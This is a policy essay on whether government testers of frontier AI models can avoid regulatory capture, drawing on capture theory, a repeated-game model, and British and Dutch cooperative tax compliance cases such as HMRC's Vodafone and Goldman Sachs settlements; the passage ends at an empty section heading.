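# Can Government Testing of Frontier AI Models Avoid Regulatory Capture? Lessons from Cooperative Tax Compliance

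## What capture is, and why testing relies on cooperation

Several governments run public bodies that examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has a testing centre in its Commerce Department (the US centre). Both try to examine models before their public release, which is called pre-deployment testing, and both deal with the small number of companies that build them (the developers).

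*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made three arguments that support testing early: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread quickly. It called for a duty on developers to register and report, and considered licences and enforcement powers. The British and American testers instead work mostly by agreement. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) noted that the US centre had no mandate to make companies report AI incidents, and that national institutes often get less access to a model than the developer's own testers.

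A tester in this position needs the unreleased model, an engineer who can explain odd results, and enough goodwill to get the next model too, and only the developer can provide these. Suppose the tester finds, ten days before a launch, that an ordinary user can get the model to break its safety rules by chatting with it for an afternoon. If the tester publishes a blunt report, the developer may lose customers and the tester may lose early access to the next model. A milder report avoids both losses, at least for a while. Can a public tester keep working on these terms without drifting towards the milder report? Tax authorities have dealt with large companies on rather similar terms for about twenty years.

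### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of a public body's decisions away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it oversees. Much of the modern debate goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. In his account, an industry gives political parties votes and resources in return for the use of the state's power to coerce, which no company has. It may then get subsidies, fixed prices, curbs on substitute products or, best of all, barriers against new rivals. One of Stigler's examples is the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but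 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one.

Those two states make a good story, but the wider statistics are weaker. Stigler found looser limits in states with long average rail hauls, where trucks threatened the railways less, and read this as the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that such states may simply have had fewer people per square mile, so that heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. A sensible rule and a captured rule would then leave the same pattern in the data. (They also observe that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in Stigler's article.)

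Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and journalists have diagnosed capture far too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission would come to share the railways' view as it aged. The letter is evidence only that Olney, who had a stake in the matter, expected the railways to capture the Commission, but writers have quoted it for decades as evidence that they did.

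Their own definition is stricter. Capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, either in the law or in how officials apply it. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- set out what the public interest required, in terms that evidence or argument could defeat;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
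- show that the industry acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the American market for decades, as perhaps the closest thing to a proven case, and even there they find the third element hard to prove.

Under this standard, the public interest might require the tester with the mild report to disclose every serious weakness in time for people to act on it. Comparing the draft with the published version could show a shift. But if the tester softened the wording unprompted because it was worried about access to the next model, the developer took no action, so the case would not count as capture under this definition, even though the public is just as badly informed. It is therefore useful to have a second term,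 leniency, for treatment softer than the rules or the facts justify, whatever its cause. Leniency is evidence of capture but not proof of it, since overwork, caution and error can also produce it.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak when regulation still does more good than harm. They also identify corrosive capture, a category Stigler's theory mostly overlooked, in which firms weaken rules or enforcement instead of obtaining rules that shut out competitors. A softened test report would be corrosive capture. The capture could still be weak if the developer privately learned of the fault and fixed it, but it would be strong if the tester's name on a mild report reassured people who would otherwise have been careful.

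### Money, information and outlook

The most familiar means of capture are money and jobs. Stigler had in mind campaign contributions and less direct favours, such as legal work for a congressman's firm. Officials who hope for a job in the industry have a similar reason to be agreeable. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes for industry-friendly decisions and, a little over a year later, left for a vice-presidency at a regulated company. They treat this only as grounds for suspicion. Threats can have the same effect as bribes, for instance when a regulator gives way for fear of political or legal retaliation. A tester who fears losing access is in much the same position, even if nobody has made a threat.

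A regulator can be captured without money changing hands if it depends on the firm for information. The firm knows its own business better than the regulator does, and it largely decides what the regulator sees. In AI testing, Mehta proposes discounting testers' hours according to their access. An hour with the model's full weights and internals would count as 1, an hour with permission to train the model further as 0.7, an hour through an interface with raised usage limits as 0.4, and an hour through the ordinary interface as 0.2. Mehta says these values are placeholders, but under them a hundred hours through the ordinary interface would count as only twenty. A tester with such limited access might sincerely write a report that is too favorable to the firm.

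Capture can also come from a shared outlook, which Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture, a term they take from the legal scholar James Kwak. Officials who deal with the same industry for years may start to see problems as the industry does, perhaps without noticing the change. This is probably the hardest kind of capture to establish, because Carpenter and Moss still ask for evidence that firms set out to shape the officials' views. Showing that the two sides mix is a poor substitute for that evidence. Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and researchers at policy institutes, still concluded that industry self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

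### The same conditions feed both

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in the "Tripartism" chapter of *Responsive Regulation*, argue that governments mostly cannot encourage cooperation and discourage capture separately. Part of their evidence is an earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. Agencies were more likely to favour cooperation over prosecution if they oversaw few companies, if those companies belonged to a single industry, if the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and if many inspectors had worked in the industry. These conditions may produce productive trust, since people cooperate more readily when they expect to meet again, but the findings could equally well describe agencies that industry has won over.

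Testing of frontier models fits the description closely. The developers are few, form one industry, come back with each new model, and employ many of the people who know how to test these models.

The usual protections against capture also weaken cooperation. Rotating officials, narrowing their discretion, or giving one agency many industries to watch makes corrupt bargains harder, but each also removes something cooperation needs, such as acquaintance, flexibility, or the expectation of meeting again. A power to punish is not a complete answer either, because officials who can punish can take bribes not to. The Australian research suggested, on data that Ayres and Braithwaite call highly speculative, that corruption was more likely in agencies that were both close to their industry and regularly imposed sanctions on it.

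### A repeated game

Ayres and Braithwaite use game theory to make the argument more precise, starting from a pollution example by the political scientist John Scholz. If the agency overlooks technicalities and the firm makes an honest effort, 100 tons of sulphur a year stay out of the air and the firm spends $2 million. If the firm cheats a trusting agency, it spends $1 million and only 50 tons stay out. If the agency accepts the firm's effort and then insists on the letter of the rules, 125 tons stay out and the firm spends $4 million. If both are hostile, 75 tons stay out and the firm spends $3 million. In any single year, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual hostility. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the standard way out of it is to repeat the game.

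The same structure can describe a tester and a developer, using illustrative payoffs. Each round is one model release. The developer cooperates by handing over the model early and answering questions truthfully. The tester cooperates by keeping commercial secrets and allowing time for repairs, while still reporting what it found. If both cooperate, each gets 3 per round. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 (the temptation) and the other gets 0. If both defect, each gets 1. Each side cooperates until the other defects, then never cooperates again.

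The discount factor *d*, which lies between 0 and 1, also matters. It measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now, and it is low for a player who is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

A traitor gains 5 − 3 = 2 today and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round. All the later rounds together are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) present rounds, so betrayal does not pay as long as 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 2. That works out as *d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. (Scholz's pollution figures happen to give 0.5 as well, for the agency and for the firm.)

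Now suppose the two sides reach a different understanding, in which the tester keeps its reports mild, the developer is generous with access and praise, and each side gets 4. The public is worse off, but it is not a player in the game. A side that betrays the other would now gain only 1 in that round and lose 3 in each later round, so the bargain holds if *d* ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. Two parties who are too impatient or too unsure of the future for honest cooperation can still keep a captured bargain going.

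The cost of hostility matters too. A tester with no legal backstop, that is, no power to compel disclosure or punish, can do little to a developer that stops cooperating. If hostility still leaves the developer with 2.5 instead of 1, its thresholds rise:

| Lowest discount factor at which the developer keeps the bargain | Hostility pays it 1 | Hostility pays it 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest cooperation (3 per round) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
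| Captured bargain (4 per round) | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Without a backstop, then, honest cooperation demands a very patient developer, while the captured bargain remains fairly easy to keep.

None of this proves that capture will happen. Both bargains are stable above 0.5 in the first column, and the model does not predict which one the parties will choose. The lower threshold comes entirely from the assumption that the captured bargain has a higher payoff; at 3 per round, it would have no advantage. The game also treats each organisation as a single decision-maker and assumes that each side notices betrayal at once, which is doubtful when the developer controls what the tester sees.

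Ayres and Braithwaite model capture differently, as a regulator giving some weight to the firm's payoff alongside its own. With the payoffs above, a weight of more than one-fifth makes the regulator prefer tolerating a cheating firm to fighting it. Above two-fifths, it is also no longer tempted to betray a firm that cooperates. Where that second effect turns mutual hostility into mutual cooperation, they call the result "efficient capture" and welcome it. Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, since the public gains. With these payoffs, however, the regulator starts tolerating cheating at the lower weight, and a firm that can cheat safely has no reason to settle for mutual cooperation.

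### Adding a third player

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy, tripartism, adds a public interest group to the relationship between regulator and firm. This could be a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental group in pollution control. The group and all its members see everything the regulator sees. The group also takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. In their simplest example, elected union safety representatives accompany the inspector around the workplace, receive the inspection report, and can take enforcement action themselves if the inspector wrongly declines to.

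These rights mainly make capture harder. A firm that wants to cheat without being exposed must now win over the group as well as the regulator. If several groups have these rights, it must win over all of them, including any whose members can't be persuaded. If outsiders in the illustrative game exposed the captured bargain in one round out of four and reduced its payoff to zero in that round, its average payoff would fall from 4 to 3, which is no better than the payoff from honest cooperation.

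The third party could be captured too, or be so combative that it wrecks the cooperation. Scholz found in a study of 34 American states that labour involvement was associated with less effective safety enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the causation may run the other way, and that unions which could only file complaints were hardly taking part. They argue that a group without information attacks honest firms and cheats alike because it cannot tell them apart, and that access would make it more reasonable. This is plausible, but they admit that their case for tripartism is purely theoretical. They also name corporate tax as an area where a suitable group is hard to find. In AI testing, the problem would more likely be that the files may contain trade secrets and instructions that nobody should circulate.

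### Cooperative compliance in tax

Companies have long known far more about their own affairs than tax inspectors do. Some tax authorities have responded with cooperative compliance, in which a company discloses its tax risks early and gets early certainty and fewer audits in return. According to IBFD's *Cooperative Compliance* (2021), the approach arose separately in Australia, Ireland, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States in the early 2000s, as compliance grew more burdensome and tax authorities ran short of resources. More than twenty jurisdictions have since adopted some form of it.

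The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, turned these experiments into a doctrine. Its *Study into the Role of Tax Intermediaries* (2008) began with the problem of aggressive tax planning, which companies typically carry out with help from accountants and other advisers. It recommended an "enhanced relationship" of trust and cooperation between tax authorities and large businesses. HMRC, the British tax authority, produced the study for the OECD's tax forum and promised taxpayers greater certainty, quicker answers and lower costs. Five years later, the OECD's *Co-operative Compliance* gave the approach its present name and put new weight on the tax control framework, a company's internal system for finding and managing its own tax risks. This mattered because an authority that can check such a system has an objective basis for trusting the company, beyond its officials' impressions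 of the people who run it.

According to the OECD's *Tax Morale II*, the tax authority promises commercial awareness, impartiality, proportionality, openness and responsiveness, and the company promises disclosure and transparency. The stated aim is the right amount of tax at the right time. Commercial awareness and impartiality can conflict, and much depends on which the authority puts first in a hard case. The publication also warns that an authority may spend heavily on service to companies that tell it little in return. It describes how Colombia tries to prevent favouritism by fixing the procedures in law and applying the same penalties to companies inside and outside the cooperative schemes.

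Tax is a useful comparison because tax officials face many of the same pressures as AI testers. Although they have legal powers that most AI testers lack, they deal repeatedly and confidentially with a limited number of powerful firms, and they rely on those firms to reveal problems that an outsider might never find. Tax programmes have also run long enough for auditors, courts and parliaments to examine them, and their results can be measured in money. When officials settle a case for too little, an auditor with access to the file can sometimes calculate the shortfall.

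## Britain: relationship managers and the large tax settlements

In 2012 British auditors reviewed five of HMRC's large tax settlements with the help of a retired judge. They concluded that all five were for reasonable amounts, but that officials had departed from the normal approval procedure each time. By then HMRC's settlements with Vodafone and Goldman Sachs had become public scandals, and many people took them as proof that HMRC had grown too friendly with big companies.

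### One official for each company

HMRC had intended to become friendlier to large companies. Concerns about its relations with them prompted the 2006 Review of Links with Large Business, led by its former chairman, Sir David Varney. Taxation (2006), a magazine for tax advisers, listed eight key proposals from the Review, including advance rulings, in which HMRC tells a company before a transaction goes ahead how it will be taxed. The Review also proposed quicker decisions and benefits for companies that kept their tax risks low.

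HMRC had already begun, in April 2006, to give each of the largest companies a relationship manager, an official who was its single point of contact. *Management of large business Corporation Tax* (2007), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, says that HMRC's Large Business Service handled corporation tax for only 700 businesses. They paid £23.8 billion of it in 2006-07, or 54 per cent of the national total.

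HMRC's consultation paper *Large Business compliance* (2017) describes the relationship manager's job. The manager assesses the company's tax risk, discusses the assessment with the company, plans HMRC's enquiries, calls in specialists, and makes sure the company's own questions are answered on time. The assessment starts with risks inherent in the company, such as its size, its foreign structure and how fast it is changing. The manager then considers whether the company's behaviour reduces or increases these risks, looking at how open it is, whether its systems produce correct figures, and whether it uses tax planning with no real commercial purpose. Finally, the manager checks whether the amount of tax the company pays looks plausible. A huge and complicated company can therefore still be rated low-risk.

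A low-risk company normally had a full review only every two or three years, while other large businesses had one every year. HMRC trusted it to raise difficult questions itself and otherwise mostly left it alone. In exchange, the company had to warn HMRC of contentious matters, explain how it managed its tax risks and avoid aggressive tax planning. Most large businesses did not have the low-risk rating, and HMRC could withdraw it from those that did. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Minutes of Evidence*, Dave Hartnett, the senior official at the centre of both later disputes, told MPs that HMRC had planned very little contact with low-risk companies, but that the companies had objected.

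Britain's tax authority had good reason to sort companies by risk. In early 2007, 58 per cent of open enquiries into large businesses concerned less than £500,000 each, and the National Audit Office expected them to bring in less than one per cent of the additional tax from all enquiries. One per cent of the enquiries, each concerning more than £100 million, accounted for 43 per cent of the tax at stake. Inspectors opened enquiries wherever they saw tax at risk, whether or not anyone had time to finish them.

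The same official looks after the relationship and rates the company, which is the weak point. This manager also supervised the specialists' estimates of how much tax was at stake, which HMRC used to help decide where to send its staff. A manager who had come to see things the company's way could do harm through the ratings and estimates without signing a settlement.

Relationship managers could not agree large settlements alone. Under the rules described in the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2010-11 Accounts* (2011), from November 2009 a case worth more than £100 million had to go to a panel of senior officials, the High Risk Corporates Programme Board, if HMRC proposed to give up any of the issues or accept less than the full amount. The Board could approve a settlement only by consensus. Any single issue worth more than £250 million also needed the signatures of two of HMRC's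 commissioners, the people legally responsible for collecting tax. In both scandals, the commissioners bypassed the Board, and the relationship managers played little part.

### More tax, and faster

The Board took its name from a programme that HMRC started in 2006 for companies that had many old disputes and were inclined to avoid tax. Senior people from HMRC and the company met, assigned many staff to the case and worked to a deadline. By March 2011 the programme had brought in £9.2 billion. HMRC (2013) put its additional revenue from large businesses in general at £34 billion over seven years.

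These are large sums, but they don't show how much of the money came from cooperation. HMRC had its usual legal powers throughout and would have collected some of the tax anyway. In September 2010 it reviewed the earliest companies in the programme and found them more open and less inclined to aggressive avoidance. It could not tell how far the programme had caused this, because the economy, some court rulings and the rules on disclosing avoidance schemes had also changed. Additional tax is also an awkward measure of cooperative compliance, because it falls when companies start paying the right amount without a dispute and excludes any money that officials gave up.

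The evidence on speed is better. In 2006-07 HMRC closed more than 1,700 enquiries at least five years old, though nearly as many remained open. The four largest settlements that the auditors later examined took two to ten months to negotiate, though some of the disputes concerned accounts from as far back as the mid-1990s. Companies and accountancy firms told the National Audit Office that they liked the new pace. The auditors were more wary. A deadline gives both sides a reason to drop issues they might otherwise have fought over, and the auditors had seen the Board give up finely balanced arguments.

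### Vodafone

The Vodafone dispute concerned interest payments within the group. The National Audit Office's *Settling large tax disputes* (2012) describes it as the case of an unnamed "Company D", but the facts fit Vodafone. The group had bought a foreign company by exchanging shares, and arranged the purchase so that one European subsidiary owed another a great deal of money. The second subsidiary received billions of euros in interest, paid little or no tax on it, and did not pass it on to the British parent.

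Britain's controlled foreign companies rules addressed this kind of arrangement by letting HMRC tax a British parent on the profits of a lightly taxed foreign subsidiary. The parent could avoid this tax by showing that saving British tax was not a main purpose of the arrangement (the "motive test"), or by relying on the European right to set up a business in another member state. In 2006, in a case brought by Cadbury Schweppes, the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain could apply its rules to subsidiaries elsewhere in the European Community only in narrow circumstances.

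Company D then argued that the British rules could never meet the Court's conditions. It lost before the tax commissioners who heard appeals, won in the High Court and lost again in the Court of Appeal, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. That ended the general argument, but the company could still argue that its subsidiary passed the motive test, or that its circumstances fell outside the narrow range of cases in which the European Court still allowed such rules to apply. If it won on either point, it would owe no tax on the interest.

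Neither side took these questions to court. After four months of talks in 2010, they agreed to treat part of the subsidiary's profits as a dividend paid to the parent. Since a dividend is taxable only when the parent receives it, HMRC charged no interest for the earlier years. It also let the company pay part of the bill over five years, interest-free, and agreed not to apply the rules to the subsidiary for certain future years unless the facts or the law changed. IBTimes' *Vodafone* gives the total as £1.25 billion.

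It is unclear whether Vodafone's settlement was too low. In *Prem Sikka writes* (2011), Sikka, one of HMRC's fiercest critics, repeated a rumour that the true liability was about £6 billion, which HMRC and Vodafone both denied. He also pointed out that Vodafone had set aside about £2.2 billion in its accounts for the dispute. That figure has a firmer basis, but a company normally sets aside what it thinks it may have to pay, which may differ from what a court would have awarded.

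The size of the claim matters in judging the settlement. If each of the company's two defences had an independent, even chance of success, HMRC would win one time in four, because it had to defeat both. A £6 billion claim would then be worth £1.5 billion on average, which is more than the settlement, while a £2.2 billion claim would be worth £550 million, which is less than half of it. These odds are invented, and the auditors did not publish the amount that HMRC would have claimed, so outsiders cannot do the calculation properly. Sir Andrew Park, the retired tax judge who advised the auditors and could read the file, thought that the company had a good chance on both defences and that HMRC had done well.

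The procedure was much worse. Hartnett, then Permanent Secretary for Tax, and another commissioner agreed the deal in principle at a meeting with the company, and the same two then signed it. They did not send it to the Programme Board, although it met the criteria for referral. HMRC's published strategy of 2007 also told officials not to "split the difference" on all-or-nothing questions, and whether the rules applied to this subsidiary looks very much like such a question. Park answered that if the settlement did break the strategy, the strategy was at fault.

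### Goldman Sachs

The Goldman Sachs case involved far less money, but the judgment in *UK Uncut Legal Action Ltd v HM Revenue and Customs & Anor* (Nicol, 2013) is detailed enough to follow the case almost day by day. The bank had paid bonuses as options on shares in specially created companies. The options were worth little when employees received them and much more when they used them. Goldman Sachs argued that it owed employer's national insurance, a payroll charge, only on the value when the options were received, while HMRC wanted to charge it on the value when they were used.

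More than twenty other companies that had used the same scheme settled in 2005, paying the full charge but no interest. HMRC offered Goldman Sachs the same terms and warned that interest would keep building up if it refused. Goldman Sachs refused, and five years later it was still in court, arguing among other things that HMRC had billed the wrong company in the group. If that was right, HMRC had missed the deadline for billing the right one.

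On 19 November 2010 Hartnett and some colleagues met the bank to deal with this and several other disputes. Goldman Sachs agreed to pay the national insurance in full, and HMRC gave up the interest. HMRC could legally have charged it, but Hartnett believed there was a legal obstacle. The lawyers running the case could have corrected him, but nobody had asked them. Of three technical disputes, the bank conceded two and HMRC one. HMRC also dropped a possible challenge to the bank's employment arrangements. HMRC kept no record of the meeting. The officials did not tell the bank that the Programme Board would have to approve the deal, because they had not realised this themselves.

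The Board met on 30 November and accepted everything except the waiver of interest. It wanted interest from 2005, because otherwise Goldman Sachs would have gained by holding out longer than everyone else. The bank accused HMRC of bad faith and threatened to withdraw from a voluntary code of practice on tax for banks. That same day the Chancellor of the Exchequer had announced that the fifteen leading banks, including Goldman Sachs, had signed the code.

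Hartnett wrote to a colleague on 7 December that the risks included "major embarrassment" to the Chancellor, to HMRC and to the two of them. The next day HMRC's lawyers discussed the deal and struggled to justify leaving out the interest. Their chief, Anthony Inglese, nevertheless advised that HMRC could lawfully either demand it or let it go. On 9 December Hartnett and Melanie Dawes, a second commissioner, decided to let the deal stand, with the Board's chair, Freda Chaloner, in the room. So one of the two people who decided whether to honour the agreement had made the mistake himself. They kept no record of the meeting, and the reasons were first written down in an email almost three months later.

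All this might have stayed inside HMRC if Osita Mba, one of its lawyers, had not reported it in 2011.

### The committee and HMRC

Mba's disclosures led to hearings before the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, whose December 2011 report strongly criticised HMRC. UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on handling of tax disputes* (2011) gives the committee's main charges: officials had approved deals they had negotiated themselves, and senior witnesses had given imprecise and possibly misleading answers. The committee also said that large companies seemed to get better terms than small ones, and that HMRC had left itself open to the suspicion that its relations with large companies were "too cosy". The auditors estimated that up to £8 million in interest from Goldman Sachs had been lost, while a whistleblower estimated up to £20 million. The committee was also worried that whistleblowers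 faced threats of dismissal.

The National Audit Office put the tax under consideration in some 2,700 open questions with the largest companies at £25.5 billion. HMRC makes such estimates before it knows the facts or allows for any reliefs, and the auditors had noted that they were not tax owed. Margaret Hodge, the committee's chair, was therefore wrong to speak of more than £25 billion "outstanding in unresolved tax bills", and Sikka was wrong to call the same money uncollected.

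HMRC (2011) rejected the charge of systemic failure and pointed out that a recent audit had found its processes robust. The auditors had checked 27 settlements worth £8.8 billion and found that HMRC followed its procedures in a substantial majority of them. But four of the exceptions were among the largest settlements. HMRC had reduced the team and bypassed the Board in these cases because it thought the commissioners and experts already involved knew enough. The auditors also found a gap in the rules. One settlement worth more than £400 million, in which HMRC gave up issues worth a further £400 million, didn't need the commissioners' approval because no single issue in it reached £250 million.

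The committee and HMRC disagreed most sharply about secrecy. The committee wanted the details of individual cases. HMRC replied that it could disclose a taxpayer's information only to help it carry out its functions, and that giving evidence about companies in Parliament would make tax harder to collect. The committee said that the law did not absolutely bar disclosure and that the commissioners had chosen to withhold the details. MPs had learned about Goldman Sachs from a whistleblower and the press. They could establish who had signed what, but could not tell whether the amounts were fair.

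### Five settlements under review

Unlike the committee, the National Audit Office could see HMRC's files, because it has a legal right to examine them. It asked Park to review five settlements worth £3.6 billion in total: the four large ones that had bypassed the Board, and the one with Goldman Sachs. For each, he considered whether HMRC had got at least what it could reasonably have expected from going to court, allowing for the risk, cost and delay.

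| Company | What HMRC obtained | Who approved it | Park's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nearly £300m more in taxable gains, hundreds of millions more in taxable profits, and a further sum in tax | Two commissioners, one of whom had negotiated | Reasonable |
| B | Several hundred million pounds for past years, and about as much again for future ones | Two commissioners, one of whom had negotiated | Better for HMRC than for the company |
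| C | Almost £750m over prices charged within the group, and a sum in the low hundreds of millions over foreign subsidiaries | Two commissioners, neither of whom had negotiated | Good |
| D (apparently Vodafone) | More than £1bn | Two commissioners, both of whom had negotiated | Good |
| E (Goldman Sachs) | The full national insurance, without interest, and two of three technical disputes | The negotiators, then two commissioners after the Board objected | Reasonable as a whole |

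This is strong evidence against the idea that HMRC was giving money away. Park had spent his career on tax cases, had no stake in these, and saw every paper he asked for. These were also the cases that had gone most obviously wrong, so the selection favoured the critics. In case C, one of the company's own experts seems to have thought that HMRC had got too much.

But his method had limits. He worked mainly from HMRC's papers and its written answers to his questions, and for two of the five deals there was no note of the meeting that settled them. The National Audit Office kept his full reports confidential, so readers can see his conclusions but only part of his reasoning. Five very large cases are also weak evidence about HMRC's thousands of smaller ones.

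The Goldman Sachs finding is the weakest. Park thought the waiver would have been unreasonable if national insurance and interest had been the only matters in dispute. He considered it reasonable because giving up the interest may have persuaded the bank to concede other points. Yet HMRC's strategy told officials to deal with each dispute on its own merits, and Hartnett himself had written in 2007 that there would be "no horsetrading between unrelated points". The auditors reconciled the settlement with the strategy by reading the strategy narrowly. It defined a forbidden "package deal" as a single payment not divided among the issues, and in this settlement each issue had its own figure. HMRC tightened the wording in 2011 to rule out trading one issue for another. The auditors doubted that this was realistic, because when two sides settle six disputes at once, what happens on one will affect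 the others.

The auditors also explained why HMRC's own staff had been so suspicious. HMRC had shut some of its specialists out of the final talks and never properly told them why it had settled. These specialists knew their own part of the case and could see that HMRC had given something up, but not what it had gained elsewhere. The auditors thought the specialists' worries were reasonable given what they knew.

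### UK Uncut goes to court

UK Uncut Legal Action, a campaign group against tax avoidance, asked the High Court to declare the Goldman Sachs deal unlawful. It tried to cast doubt on Park's review by citing an email in which Hartnett described a conversation with Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office. According to Hartnett, Morse had told his staff that he expected the review to find nothing of substance. The group took this as a hint about what the review should find. Nicol thought it was more likely a prediction, and he gave Park's conclusions full weight.

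UK Uncut's best argument was that concern about embarrassment had influenced the decision. HMRC accepted that its officials should not act to protect their own reputations or the Chancellor's. Hartnett admitted that he had considered the Chancellor's embarrassment, but swore that his own had played no part. The email of 7 December suggests that it did. But UK Uncut had not applied to cross-examine Hartnett, and Nicol would not find that he had given false evidence without letting him answer the accusation. Nicol also held that the commissioners would have made the same decision without considering the Chancellor's embarrassment.

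Nicol dismissed the claim in May 2013, though he called the settlement "not a glorious episode in the history of the Revenue". The law gives the commissioners wide discretion to seek the best overall return. Nicol thought this allowed them to consider the damage to their relationship with Goldman Sachs, the bank's threat to leave the code, and HMRC's reputation for keeping its word. UK Uncut had not argued that the decision was irrational, so he did not have to decide whether it was wise.

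This part of the judgment matters most for capture. Goldman Sachs had joined a voluntary scheme and the government had boasted about it, so the bank could threaten to leave when HMRC asked for interest. The more an authority values a company's cooperation, the more it has to lose if the company withdraws it, and an English court found nothing unlawful in giving way to avoid that loss.

The case still falls short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The bank did put pressure on HMRC, and HMRC was lenient if the interest is considered by itself. But their definition requires consistent or repeated favours, and Park found that the public had not lost out from the settlement as a whole. A better description might be that senior officials made a careless mistake and then found it too awkward to undo.

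### The reforms, and Google

The committee had asked for an independent assessor, established by statute, to check every settlement above £100 million and a random sample of those above £10 million, and to report to Parliament each year. HMRC agreed to much of this but kept the checking in-house. It gave one of its own commissioners the role of Tax Assurance Commissioner, who does not deal with companies about their tax affairs. The Tax Assurance Commissioner and two other commissioners must approve any settlement with more than £100 million of tax at stake. HMRC also promised to review a sample of settled cases of all sizes, and has since published a code of governance for tax disputes and annual reports by the Tax Assurance Commissioner.

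The rule separating negotiators from deciders would have stopped Hartnett and his colleague from approving the Vodafone deal. The Goldman Sachs settlement was also above the threshold, so the commissioners would have had to review it. But such a check works only if the company knows to expect it. The Board caught the missing interest in 2010, but too late, because Goldman Sachs already believed it had a deal. So the auditors also recommended telling companies that an agreement in principle is not final. This costs nothing and may have been the most useful of the reforms.

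Writing in Tax Journal after the judgment, Bullock went further, arguing that the strategy's rigid rules had themselves caused mistakes. He wanted HMRC to have more freedom to compromise, overseen by outsiders, preferably judges like Park. Australia has used former judges to review settlements. HMRC, by contrast, hoped that its new internal checks would make outside reviews like Park's unnecessary, although the National Audit Office would keep its access to the files.

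The new arrangements came under public scrutiny in January 2016, when Google announced that it would pay £130 million in tax and interest for the years since 2005, after a six-year enquiry. Ministers called this a success, while critics thought it tiny compared with Google's British sales. The Public Accounts Committee took evidence from Google and HMRC, but HMRC would not explain how it had arrived at the figure, citing confidentiality. The committee reported that February that the lack of transparency made it impossible to judge whether the amount was right. It added that the sum seemed disproportionately small for the size of Google's business in Britain. Size is a poor guide to the tax due, however, because corporation tax is charged on profits, not sales.

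## The Netherlands: supervision by agreement

In 2005 the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration began to sign agreements with large companies about how the two sides would deal with each other. This was more explicit than HMRC's approach, in which HMRC decided for itself which large companies to trust and the companies signed nothing. The Dutch administration called its approach horizontal monitoring, because it would put companies and the tax authority on a more equal footing.

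The scheme grew out of two opposing complaints about tax officials. Officials had made an unlawful deal with the residents of De Vinkenslag, a mobile home park in Maastricht, over how to assess their profits, and the outcry led to stricter rules. Large companies told the finance ministry in 2004 that tax officials had a "them and us" mentality and that their audits were slow, opaque and unlikely to find much. According to *Tax supervision* (Stevens, Pheijffer and colleagues, 2012), the report of a committee that evaluated the scheme for the government, the authority's managers were receptive to the companies' criticism. The minutes of the meetings remained unpublished. The companies therefore helped change how they were supervised, but Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the public lost by it before calling this capture.

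### What a company signs

The authority started with twenty very large companies, most of them publicly listed. The State Secretary for Finance promised parliament that tax law would be no more lenient for them than for anyone else. Academics wanted to know what the companies were signing, and in 2006, at the Senate's request, the State Secretary released an anonymised agreement. By 2010 the authority had a standard text, from which officials could depart only in exceptional cases.

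In this covenant, the company promises to maintain controls and audits good enough to produce a tax return that follows the law and has no material errors. It also promises to raise, as soon as possible, any tax question on which the two sides might disagree, and to answer requests for information quickly and completely. In return, the authority promises a prompt opinion on such questions and a prompt final assessment. According to the Leiden Law Blog, the two sides argue about such questions before the company files its return, rather than afterward as under ordinary supervision. The covenant is a private-law agreement with no specific basis in tax law, and both sides keep all their ordinary legal rights.

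They can therefore still go to court when they disagree. The finance minister told parliament in 2010 that disagreement would not end a covenant as long as the company was fully open, but that companies should not keep probing the limits of the law. If the authority ended a covenant, tax secrecy would probably keep the public from finding out.

Before signing an agreement with a company, officials draw up a profile of it, discuss the scheme with its managers, judge whether it is willing and able to comply, and try to settle its old disputes. They analyse its tax control framework (its internal system for managing tax risks) only after signing, and then adjust their checks to the quality of that framework. The authority compares the checks on a company to the layers of an onion, starting with the company's own controls, followed by its internal auditors and then its external auditor. Officials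 are supposed to rely on the layers they find sound and do only the checking that is still needed.

This lets officials test whether a company can be trusted, if they examine its framework and know what a good one is. The authority declined to set minimum requirements because companies differ so much, and its officials told the committee that they struggled to say when a framework was good enough. They also made almost no use of external auditors' work, although the onion model depended on it. In March 2012, 954 medium-sized businesses had covenants, but the authority's records listed only 479 medium-sized businesses, with or without a covenant, where officials knew how well the controls worked in practice. Officials therefore lacked this knowledge for at least 475 of the businesses with covenants.

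### Small firms and their advisers

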